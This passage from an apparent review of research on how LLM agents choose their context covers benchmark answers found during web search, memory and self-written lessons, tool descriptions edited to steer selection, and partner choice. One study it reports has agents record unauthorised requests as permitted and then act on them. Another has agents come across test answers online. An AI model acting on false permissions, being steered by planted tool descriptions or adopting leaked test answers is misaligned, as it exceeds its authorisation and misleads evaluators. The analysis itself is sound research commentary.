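|---|---|---|
| Agent read enough evidence for the criterion | 90.4% | 72.9% |
| Passed after reading it | 82.7% | 84.2% |
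| Passed without reading it | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Passed overall | 76.9% | 68.2% |

Agents that found the evidence did about equally well in both settings. Hua and Lian therefore calculated how agents would have scored in the full workplace if they had found the evidence as often as they did in the folders, with their pass rates otherwise unchanged:

$$0.904\times 84.2+0.096\times 23.2\approx 78.3.$$

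With unrounded figures, the result is 78.4%, slightly more than the 76.9% that agents achieved with the folders, so the difference in access accounts for the whole gap. Applying Kitagawa's formula to the same counts gives a selection part of about 10.6 points and a response part of about −1.4 points.

The calculation assumes that agents would have passed the criteria for which they missed the evidence as often as those for which they found it. This may be too optimistic, since a record that is hard to find may also be hard to interpret. But when the folders raised access, the pass rate rose almost as much as the calculation predicts, so the assumption can't be far wrong for these tasks.

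The selection part here is not due only to the agents' choices, because the files they could choose from also changed in two ways at once. An expert had selected the files in the folders, and there were only about nine of them. Adding 10, 100 and 700 other files to the same folder would show the effect of the number of files alone. Having one agent pick nine files for another would show how much the expert's judgement contributed.

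In one task, defending a validation study, agents did worse with the folders (65.7%) than without them (78.7%), although they found the listed evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that agents needed to understand the evidence. If so, knowing that an agent has read the evidence is not enough to describe its context, and some of the apparent difference in how agents respond to the evidence comes from what else they had read.

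### Differences between agents and between experts

The ranking of the three agents stayed the same, but the gaps between them changed:

| | Passed with folder | Passed in full workplace | Access gained with folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 79.5% | 12.8 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 65.3% | 17.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% | 59.7% | 22.3 points |

Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points in the full workplace but by only 7.7 with the folders. Hua and Lian conclude that much of this lead came from finding evidence, which a ready-made folder hardly tests. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most access from the folders, yet its gap to Claude Opus 5 only shrank from 19.8 points to 19.1. Selection therefore seems to explain about half of Grok 4.6's gap and almost none of GPT-5.6 Sol's, most of which seems to come from what the agents did with the material. Both estimates are rough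 because they rest on eight tasks from one company. In three of those tasks, the highest-scoring agent changed with the setting.

Switching from one expert's folder to the other's changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. This figure probably overstates the experts' influence, because the average ignores the direction of each difference, so variation between repeated runs pushes it up. In three of the eight tasks, both experts had picked the same files. The largest difference in any task was in one of these, the shelf-life task, where agents passed 66.7% of the criteria with one expert's folder and 80.0% with the other's. Since the files were identical, that difference can only come from variation between runs.

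One expert's first folder for a task about answering a regulator lacked a document that all 14 criteria required. A check before the runs caught the omission. Otherwise, the scores on that task would have been a poor measure of the agents.

### What search agents pick from a list

On the open web, an agent has to decide where to look and which sources to trust. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, places to stay or scholarly papers. Each agent wrote its own search query and received up to ten results, each with a title, some text and a web address. It could pick items or search again, but could not open the pages.

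A model may choose one website more often because its offers are better or appear higher in the list. To allow for this, the researchers compared items from different websites that met the same requirements, as judged by a model that did not see which website each item came from. They also rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. All 12 models still favoured some websites and avoided others. For example, all of them favoured Walmart, ten favoured Booking.com and six avoided Expedia.

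Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent picked only one of the two. The typical model picked the worse item in 68% of cases when that item came from a source the model favoured and the better item came from a source it avoided. It picked the worse item in 2% of cases when the sources were reversed, and in 19% when both sources were neutral. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers used the same runs to decide which sources a model favours. Favoured sources may also have had advantages that the list of requirements did not cover.

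Swapping the labels is a cleaner test. When the researchers kept an item's title and text but replaced a source the agents avoided with one they favoured, agents picked the item more often, by 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 3 to 24 for accommodation and 9 to 21 for papers. This may be partly because agents fill gaps in a listing with assumptions about the shop. Adding the same suitable price to both products weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points, but did not remove it.

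Such preferences can come from training. Song and colleagues trained three small models to pick the better of two products labelled with invented shop names. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later picked that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When the training pairs were balanced between shops, they picked it about half the time.

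Swapping the labels showed that the displayed source affects which item a model chooses. The results don't show how the chosen source affects later work, because the task ended when the model picked an item. They also suggest that models may choose more similarly than they have to, since for ten of the 12 most common sources, no model favoured the source while another avoided it. If the same holds when models open pages, source preferences will contribute less to the selection part of the difference between models than one might expect, even where they strongly affect what every user gets.

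### Test answers that turn up during a search

An agent that searches the web during a test may come across the answers, because people have copied many test questions to public websites. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases on six medical benchmarks, mainly using Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose searches they could inspect in full. On MedMCQA, a set of older exam questions, the agent came across the answers to 24% of the questions. The rate was 8% on the medical part of a general knowledge test and between 1% and 3% on the other four benchmarks.

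Once the agent found the solution, it usually answered correctly. On MedMCQA, its current answer was right in 19% of cases just before it found the solution and in 79% just after. The first figure is low partly because the researchers counted steps without an answer as wrong.

The effect on total scores is less certain. Wang and colleagues estimate it at up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions from a very hard benchmark. This matches the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where its searches returned no test-related addresses. But the searches found the answer itself for only three of the 149 questions, so finding it can have added at most two points. The rest of the difference may come from some questions being harder than others.

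MedMCQA allows a better estimate. The agent got 95% of the questions right when it found the answer. Finding answers added about one point to its total score if it would otherwise have got 90% of those questions right, as it did on questions without test-related search results. It added about five points if the agent would otherwise have got only 72% right, its overall result without web search.

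A comparison of three other agents on 100 questions from an older exam benchmark shows that large differences in what agents read can have little effect on their scores. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the questions, Step Deep Research for nine and Valyu for none. But Gemini scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, and Step scored 93% and 92%. Both could already answer most of the questions without searching, so reading could raise their scores only slightly.

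The three rates reflect more than the agents' choices. Valyu's search tool seems to draw on a restricted set of medical sources, so the pages may not have been available to it. The study does show both parts happening in one agent, since some of its searches led to an answer and it then usually adopted that answer. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A test of medical reasoning should block such pages, but a doctor who asks for a reliable answer may want the agent to find them.

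### How an agent writes its own future context

A page an agent has read affects its behaviour only while some trace of it stays in the context. Because models can take in only a limited amount of text at once and remember nothing between runs, many agents save notes to a file as they work. When the context is nearly full, the harness may ask the model for a summary and continue from that. After a run, the model may also write down lessons, which the harness or the agent loads before a similar task.

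Let $m_n$ be everything the agent has saved after run $n$. If the harness loads all of it, the next run starts from $(c_0,m_n)$ instead of $c_0$ alone, and the agent updates $m_n$ to $m_{n+1}$ at the end of that run. Suppose the budget agent notes that "travel costs have doubled" but not that the board approved the increase. A month later, it starts with a suspicion and no hint that the minutes exist. It could still open them, but nothing in the note points to them. One omission may therefore affect many later runs, much as an early mistake affects later steps within a single run.

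*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that completion on one benchmark of linked tasks fell from over 80% to about 45% when an agent lost its active memory and had only a long context. Errors in memory can also affect safety. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) found that models wrongly recorded up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests as permitted, and that agents acted on such false permissions in 99.0% of trials.

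### A history of easy problems

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether an agent's experience can erode a habit it learned in training, in this case running Python code on hard mathematics problems. They tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, and two versions of it that they had trained to use code. One was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The other was trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and was rewarded for both correct answers and using code. They also tested GPT-4.1-mini without further training.

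For each problem, the agent chose between writing code, with a penalty of 0.7 units, and reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2. It first solved up to five easy problems, where reasoning was usually enough, and summarised what it had learned. It then attempted a hard problem from a set of 157.

| | Used code, no easy problems first | Used code, after five | Correct, no easy problems first | Correct, after five |
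|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The use of code fell sharply in all three Qwen versions. The evidence that accuracy also fell is weaker, because the original Qwen model solved only seven fewer of the 157 problems, and the DPO version's accuracy fell and then rose again between rounds. Both specially trained versions started out more accurate than the original model and ended slightly less accurate.

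Using less code may also have been a reasonable response to the instructions. Han and colleagues write that a correct answer to a hard problem earned 5.0 units. At that reward, code is worth its extra cost if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. But the sample prompt in their paper, which contains a hard geometry problem, offers only 1.2 units for a correct answer, so code would have to raise the chance by about 42 points. An agent that skips code may be following its instructions to maximise reward rather than abandoning what it learned in training.

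This is evidence about how agents respond to their context, because the experimenters chose the easy problems and gave every agent the same kind of history. The agent contributed its strategies and summaries to that history, but the experimenters never gave it another agent's history or unrelated text of the same length. We therefore can't tell whether the agent's own experience mattered or whether any longer context would have had the same effect.

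In another experiment, eight copies of a model decided over three rounds whether to "collude", and each saw what the others had done. When two or four colluders were enough to succeed, collusion spread. When it took six or eight, early failures discouraged it, often until almost none of the copies tried. Early results mattered because each copy's action became part of the others' context. However, the sample prompt describes collusion as investing in a shared pool that makes everyone richer when enough people join, so learning to collude is hardly a sign of bad values. Experience also doesn't always undo training. In a third experiment, a bargaining game, a DPO-trained model kept to its assigned role throughout six rounds, while violations by the original model and GPT-4.1-mini increased.

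### When a lesson comes from bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) included the kind of control that the mathematics experiment lacked. The study covers 256 invented work tasks, each with two tools. Records of hundreds of runs showed that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent used the better tool, which failed by chance. A model then wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model received the full records, the result of the last run and one note, and named the tool it would use next.

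Across 11 models, the new session named the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when the note was the lesson from the failure, and in 0.4% when the note was irrelevant or a lesson from a successful run. Every session had the same records and the same information about the failure, so the increase comes from the lesson, which added an interpretation but no new evidence.

Some of these choices are defensible, since a recent failure may be a sign of a current fault when the records do not say whether failures were independent. The effect was 18 percentage points in that case, but only 4 points where the records stated that each failure was a one-off. It was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and below 10 points in the five Claude and GPT models. Nakayashiki reduced the overall rate from 11.6% to 3.1% by using the same writing instruction for successes and failures and allowing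 the model to output that nothing needed to change.

The experimenter decided which note each session received, so this isolates how a model responds to text it wrote. It doesn't test which notes an agent would look up when it has hundreds. Each model also read only its own lessons, so the models could differ because some wrote worse lessons or because some trusted their lessons more.

### Self-written and supplied instructions

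Agents can also write instructions for themselves before they start a task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, compared such instructions with supplied ones. A skill, in this sense, is a folder of written guidance, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when it seems useful. On 87 tasks, three agents worked without skills, with skills they had just written, or with skills that experts had selected. The figures are pass rates:

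| | No skills | Own skills | Experts' skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Li and colleagues traced the losses to three causes. Agents sometimes never found the skills they had written, which is a problem of selection. Sometimes they used a skill that was wrong but stated confidently, which is a problem of response. Writing skills also took effort away from the task, which would have hurt the agents even if the skills had no effect.

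The reported gains from expert-written skills are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers rejected tasks on which the conditions made no measurable difference. The size of the loss from self-written skills is also uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark.

Studies of financial tasks suggest that the main problem is the documents' content. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), agents loaded their own skills in 97.7% of runs (excluding one model), but the skills rarely improved accuracy. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports that self-written documents performed worse than pretested ones, though a smaller follow-up with four models found them slightly better than no document.

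*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a system built to create, evaluate and manage its own skills. On the tasks that these skills covered, it scored 85.2% with them, 81.2% with human-written skills and 74.9% without any. However, the developers tested their own system, and Claude Code did slightly worse with self-created skills than with human-written ones. Still, the result suggests that self-written instructions can be useful. An agent that can test and revise them may do much better than one that has to use its first draft immediately.

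None of these comparisons separates the effect of who wrote a document from the effect of its quality. Exchanging memories between models comes closer. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) describes tests in which one model built a memory from long conversations and another used it to answer questions. Most models answered more accurately when they used memories built by GPT-5.6 Luna. Different models using the same memory did well on different kinds of question. As in the handover experiments, these results are evidence that both the memory and the model reading it affect performance.

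*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to social behaviour. The researchers transplanted one agent's memory into twenty other agents, which kept their own personas, and gave that agent the others' memories in return. Memory influenced behaviour slightly more than persona did. All twenty exchanges involved the same donor and the same model, so the result might differ for an agent with a less distinctive history.

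## How agents choose tools and partners

An agent can open a file before relying on it, but it usually has to choose a tool from a name and a few lines of description. It often knows just as little about another agent it could ask for help. Whoever offers a tool or agent generally writes its description, and nothing guarantees that the description is accurate. When several options seem equally suitable, the wording, the order of the list or a stereotype can decide which one the agent picks.

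### Tools that do the same job

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a request and two tools with the same function, inputs and description, whose names differed only in the last character, 1 or 2. GPT-4.1 called the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, sometimes calling both. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, called the first correctly in 76.7% of cases and never called the second correctly.

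The researchers then added a sentence or an example to one of the two descriptions and ran each request in both orders, so that position favoured neither tool. Without any edit, each tool would average about 47% for GPT-4.1 and 38% for Qwen.

| Added to one description | GPT-4.1, edited tool | GPT-4.1, other tool | Qwen, edited tool | Qwen, other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective, call whenever possible | 78.3% | 10.5% | 66.9% | 8.5% |
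| Actively maintained | 79.7% | 18.6% | 47.7% | 27.1% |
| Developed by Google | 66.7% | 46.5% | 37.4% | 37.6% |
| An example of use | 47.3% | 41.9% | 46.7% | 29.3% |

The first edit contains an instruction, so a model that obeys it isn't necessarily misjudging the tool. But the claim that the tool is the most effective worked almost as well without the instruction (79.5% against 18.0% for GPT-4.1).

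These edits changed which tool GPT-4.1 used, but it still used at least one of the tools correctly in 78% to 81% of cases, whatever the wording. Such a small difference is expected when both tools do the same thing. In practice, competing tools differ in price, speed and reliability, so the same preference could leave the user with a more expensive, slower or less reliable tool.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, used real tools from an online marketplace. They put together ten groups of five tools that could all do the same job, such as translation or weather forecasts, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Every request ran five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once. If $P_i$ is the share of runs in which a model picks option $i$, its bias is

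$$\delta=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i-\frac15\right|.$$

The bias is the share of choices that would have to change for every option to be chosen equally often. A model that always picks the same tool has a bias of 0.8. The researchers calculated the bias separately for tools and for positions in the list. A model that always picks the first tool in the list scores 0.8 for position but 0 for tools, because the list was rotated so that every tool came first equally often.

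The seven models' average bias ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for tools and from 0.17 to 0.50 for positions. Position tended to matter more when no tool in a group stood out. Models picked a tool more often when its description resembled the request, but all seven features the researchers measured, including length and readability, explained less than 40% of the differences in how often models picked each tool. Scrambling the description of the most popular tool in each group shifted about 42% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices, while changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects.

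Training can also create a preference. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on text full of references to one tool, the model's use of that tool rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Song and colleagues had found something similar with invented shop names.

To reduce the bias, Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model list all the tools that could do the job, and software then picked one at random. The smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, though it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. *BiasBusters* measures only which tool a model picks, but the same setup could be used to test whether the choice affects the quality of the work, by comparing runs where the software picks the tool with runs where the agent picks it.

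### When the choice changes the result

Shopping experiments come closer to measuring results, because the agent's choice determines which product the user gets. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials using ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent reads them. The agent had pages open for two products from the same category, with similar prices and ratings, and had to put the better one in the cart. In some trials, the software added a sentence under one product's title, such as a claim that it was a best seller or that experts recommended it. In others, the products had equal ratings and the software gave them the same price.

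Thirty people also made 50 choices each. A lower price made them 9.4 percentage points more likely to pick a product, an added sentence 9.9 points, a higher rating 5 points, and the order of the pages 4 points. For agents, the largest effects across models and conditions exceeded 90 points, and Cherep and colleagues report that agents were often three to ten times as sensitive as people.

Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. An agent that knows nothing about the user's taste has good reason to always choose the cheaper of two equally rated products, which would produce an effect of nearly 100 points. People may care more about features that the experiment did not vary, such as colour. A large effect of page order is harder to defend. Cherep and colleagues also report that agents treated stated preferences, such as a tight budget, almost as hard rules. A more specific request may therefore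 make different agents' purchases more alike.

Some tests have a single correct choice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), agents chose from a page of eight listings that were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating. When the price difference was small, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest listing about 9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose a listing rated 0.1 stars higher in 28.7% of trials. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes.

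Models' choices of what to read affected their scores in a game about hidden prizes. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), players picked one of several baskets and could first uncover information about the contents, losing two points for each piece. Random play would score 150 points on average and the best possible play about 184. People scored 160.9. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always picked a basket without uncovering anything and scored 146.5, while GPT-4o Mini often uncovered so much that it scored only 143.0. GPT-4o uncovered about as much as people did when it had examples of human games, and it averaged 162.7 across the different prompts. The information a player uncovers is context it has chosen for itself, but the models may also have differed in how well they used that information.

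In half of the games, the game first offered players a default basket, the one with the most prizes regardless of their value. GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o were 20 points apart without the offer, but with it both earned exactly 179.54 points, as did o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The identical scores suggest that all four accepted the default. The offer worked like what psychologists call a strong situation, removing a difference between models that was clear when they chose for themselves. It also raised their scores, but only because the default was usually a good basket.

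### Choosing a colleague

Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Birds of a Feather*, studied how an agent picks another agent to work with. In each of 375 trials in July 2026, a "host" agent received a task and descriptions of six candidates and had to choose one. Five candidates were each high on one of the Big Five personality traits, and the sixth was average on all of them. The description of each high trait included a strength and a drawback. For example, the conscientious candidate was organised and reliable but slow to depart from a plan, and the agreeable one was cooperative but reluctant to disagree.

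The researchers told the host that all candidates had the same model, abilities, tools, knowledge, speed and cost. The candidates' names and order changed at random from trial to trial. All agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Before the main trials, the researchers used a questionnaire and blind ratings by a stronger model to check that the descriptions produced the intended personalities.

In the first 150 trials, the host had no personality instructions and chose the conscientious candidate 68.7% of the time, the open one 22.0% and the neurotic one 9.3%. It never chose the extraverted, agreeable or average candidate. Its choice depended largely on the task. It chose the open candidate for all 30 creative tasks, and the conscientious one for 97% of the planning and problem-solving tasks and 90% of those that required combining information. For analytical tasks, it chose the conscientious candidate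 only 60% of the time and the neurotic one 37%, usually because it expected the neurotic candidate to notice errors.

Wang and colleagues conclude that hosts treat personality as a sign of skill, even though the instructions ruled out any difference in ability. This seems right, but the design probably exaggerates the effect, because the host had to choose someone and had only personality to go on. A host that also had prices or past results might give personality much less weight. Hosts may also have neglected the agreeable candidate because a colleague who won't disagree is of little use for finding flaws.

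In the other 225 trials, the host had one of the five marked personalities itself. Hosts chose their own type in 11.1% of trials, against 16.7% if they had picked at random. Wang and colleagues suggest that preferences for certain candidates on certain tasks could produce a figure below chance by themselves. Their own data contradict this. If every host had chosen exactly as the neutral hosts did, own-type choices would have made up 20.0% of the total:

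| Host's personality | Chose its own type | Neutral hosts chose this type |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 28.9% | 68.7% |
| Open | 24.4% | 22.0% |
| Neurotic | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Extraverted | 0% | 0% |
| Agreeable | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.1% | 20.0% |

Almost the whole gap between 20.0% and 11.1% comes from the conscientious hosts. They often picked the neurotic or the open candidate instead of the conscientious one, typically reasoning that they could do the planning themselves. The extraverted and agreeable hosts never chose their own type, but across all 375 trials, hosts picked the extraverted candidate only three times and never picked the agreeable one. So the study gives good evidence that conscientious hosts looked for a partner who would complement them, but little evidence that agents in general avoid their own type.

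The researchers also found that the chosen partner's traits were an average distance of 2.51 from the host's, compared with 2.22 for random choice. This adds little, because the distance can only be 0 for the host's own type, 2 for the candidate with average traits and 2.83 for all others. Hosts that ignored their own personality and copied the neutral hosts' choices would have averaged 2.26, which is also above chance.

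The study used one small model, 15 tasks and personalities set by short prompts. The candidates never did the tasks, so it remains unknown whether the host's choice between a conscientious and an agreeable partner affects how well the team works.

In an earlier study, *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) had models play the roles of 50 people with randomly assigned hobbies, favourite colours and locations. Each person could connect with up to five others. All the models they tested, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, favoured people who shared their role's characteristics. A shared favourite colour mattered about as much as a shared hobby.

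The kind of relationship may explain the conflict with Wang and colleagues' result. When Papachristou and Yuan simulated a company's network, the models favoured well-connected people who were unlike them, and employees often linked to managers. In a network of Facebook friends, the models favoured similar people and friends of friends. Agents may choose friends for similarity and colleagues for usefulness. The two studies also used different models and characteristics, so a proper test would offer one model the same candidates, once as friends and once as colleagues.

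Early choices of partner can also influence later ones. In another simulation, new members joined a network one at a time, and all the models preferred to connect with members who already had many links. Each new link makes a member more attractive to the next arrival, so a lead that began by chance can grow. However, the agents in these simulations only formed links and did not work or talk with the partners they chose.

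### What company does to behaviour

Moltbook is a Reddit-like discussion site where AI agents write the posts and comments. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents there for a week, with about 400 sessions each. All ran on OpenClaw, a harness for long-running agents. One agent had the default setup with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the other 12, four had a different personality file, four used a different model, and four had different rules on autonomy and memory. In every session, the agents had to read recent posts, find three that interested them, and comment.

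| What differed from the default | Words per post or comment | Contradicting phrases per 100 sentences | Communities joined in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality file (4 agents) | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 | 4 to 9 |
| Model (4 agents) | 96 to 216 | 14 to 20 | 1 to 6 |
| Rules and memory (4 agents) | 66 to 93 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 11 |
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 11 | 8 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the personality file had the strongest effect on length and style. That is true of these agents, but some files nearly prescribed the result. For example, the agent that averaged nine words had instructions to speak rarely.

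Their figures suggest that the model affected where agents took part, though they write that it had surprisingly little effect. The agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed in a single community, while the default agent with Gemini took part in eight. Part of this difference could come from the prompt, which told the default agent at the start of each session to engage according to its personality file. The prompt for the four agents with other models left this out.

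More seriously, each setup had only one agent. An agent without memory visited 11 communities and a similar one with memory visited four, and Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to habit. But two agents with identical setups might have differed just as much, because one interesting thread in the first hour can influence what an agent reads and remembers for days. The 400 sessions don't solve this, since they all belong to the same history. Running several identical agents per setup would show how much of each difference is due to chance.

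The study also doesn't show how much an agent's choice of communities contributed to its style. The most argumentative agent took part mainly in communities that suit debate, such as those on philosophy and AI. Its personality file may have made it argue everywhere (a response part in Kitagawa's formula), or it may have argued more because it spent more time where others were arguing (a selection part). Comparing the agents' comments within the same community, or under the same posts, would help separate the two explanations.

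*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month and found that their posts matched their stated personalities only weakly, and even less as they interacted more. After a post received many upvotes, agents posted more, and their later posts moved further from their stated personalities. Agents also adopted the norms of the communities where they were active, but because *MoltNet* didn't assign agents to communities, some of the similarity within communities may come from agents joining those that already suited them. The drift from stated personalities doesn't necessarily conflict with Wilson and colleagues' results, because their agents could not edit their own personality files and received a reminder of them in every session, and a week may have been too short for much drift.

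A model that talks to a copy of itself has a partner with the same habits. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) recorded debates on 20 controversial topics, some between copies of one model and others between different models. The debates usually lasted 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, so that similar replies have similar numbers.

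Conversations between copies of the same model started out similar across models and became more different as they went on. The same pattern appeared when the researchers stopped assigning the copies sides for and against and just asked them to discuss. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, Grok 4.1 stayed combative, and Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, became emphatic but agreeable. Ko and Geiping also cite an Anthropic report on conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. More than 90% of those conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to an exchange of symbols, which Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state.

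Ko and Geiping compare such end states to attractors, the states that some physical systems settle into wherever they start. One of the scores they use as evidence does not support this. The score is the average squared distance between two models' final replies, divided by the spread of one model's own final replies. They count any score above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But the score can never be below 1, and it would be 2 for two models whose replies overlap completely and spread equally. Four of the eight models score less than 2. The way the models drift apart during the debates and their differences in style are better evidence.

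When different models talked to each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had talked to a copy of itself. Pairs ranged from GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which ended 68.0% closer, to Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. Some of this probably happened because two agents in the same conversation discuss the same points. But models also picked up their partners' habits of style. For example, they commented more on the conversation itself when they talked to Claude Haiku, the model that moved least towards its partners.

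Models can therefore look more different from one another when each talks with copies of itself than when they talk with other models. A copy tends to respond to a habit with more of the same habit, which is an example of what Buss called evocation. The researchers assigned all the partners, so these results show what an agent could gain or lose through its choice of partner, but not which partner it would choose.

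### How far agents' choices converge

If all agents picked the same tools and partners from the same options, the selection part of the difference between them would be zero, however much the choice affected their work. The tool experiments give some evidence that agents choose similar tools. In Blankenstein and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the largest Qwen3 model mostly favoured and avoided the same tools. Only GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, the two oldest models in the comparison, differed from this pattern.

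Models agree less when shopping. Allouah and colleagues offered Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash eight fitness watches in random positions and asked for one that would suit a typical person. Claude bought one particular Fitbit in 45% of runs, and the other two bought it in about 25%. However, none of the three models bought certain brands of stapler.

A difference of this size limits how much selection can explain. Suppose one model's users return more watches than another's, and the two models buy the Fitbit at rates that differ by 20 percentage points. The choice between the Fitbit and other watches can then account for at most 20 points of the gap in return rates. It would account for all 20 only if users always returned one kind of watch and never returned the other.

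All three models also preferred products in the top row of the page. With everything else equal, Claude was 3.4 times as likely to buy a product in the top row as in the bottom row. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini. The models differed in which columns they favoured. GPT-4.1 preferred the first, Claude the two in the middle and Gemini the two on the right. Two models may therefore buy the same watch on one page and different watches after the shop rearranges it. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference.

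Even when models agree on a choice, an agent may choose differently from task to task. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the open candidate for every creative task and hardly ever for anything else, and its choices varied very little when the same task was repeated. Preferences can also change when a model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top, and the products it bought changed substantially.

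## What agents do when no task is set

In the experiments on tools, products and colleagues, the request specified what kind of thing the agent should pick. An instruction such as "Do what you want" does not specify even that. Psychologists would call this a weak situation, and it gives agents more room to differ. If two agents start with the same open instruction, harness and files but end up with different contexts, the prompt can explain very little of the difference. Open instructions are therefore the purest test of choice, although somebody still writes the instruction and decides which tools and files are available.

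### Ten cycles with nothing to read

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) describes a small, early test of this kind, with six models and three runs per model. Each run had ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself and the harness restarted it with the full history. The agent could store and search its own memories and write to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. It had no files to open, so apart from the operator's replies, almost everything new in its context was text it had written itself.

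Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One agent, built on OpenAI's o3, invented a search algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote a program to test it and checked the program for bugs without being able to run it. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. For example, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by writing to the operator, but it began by reading its own notes. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. Every GPT-5 and o3 run was a project, and every Claude Opus 4.1 run was philosophical, while Grok 4 had one run of each pattern.

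Szeider calls some models' behaviour deterministic, but three runs are too few to show that. A model that follows a pattern 70% of the time would follow it in all three runs about a third of the time. The prompt also gave the model some direction by describing it as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", and the harness restarted the model after every cycle, so no agent could stop early.

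Letting agents stop can greatly change how their conversations go. When Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before reaching the "spiritual bliss" state.

After the tenth cycle, Szeider gave every agent's history to each of the six models and asked each model to rate its own level of experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). He does not claim that the ratings reveal real experience, but they show how models respond to a context that another model produced. Grok 4 rated itself 1.0 on average when given its own histories and 9.3 when given those of Claude Sonnet 4. By the calculation used for Ana and Ben, the model that answered accounts for 49% of the variation in these ratings, the model that wrote the history for 29%, and the interaction between the two, including chance, for 22%.

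### Four workplaces that never change

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents folders they had built for four public-service workplaces: a city dividing a budget among residents' proposals, a hospital planning its wards, a college putting together a course catalogue, and a team monitoring waterways. Each folder held records, procedures, a schedule and descriptions of the people involved. It also contained matters that needed a decision, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the data, and the correct decision followed from the records. An expert in each field checked that the material was plausible.

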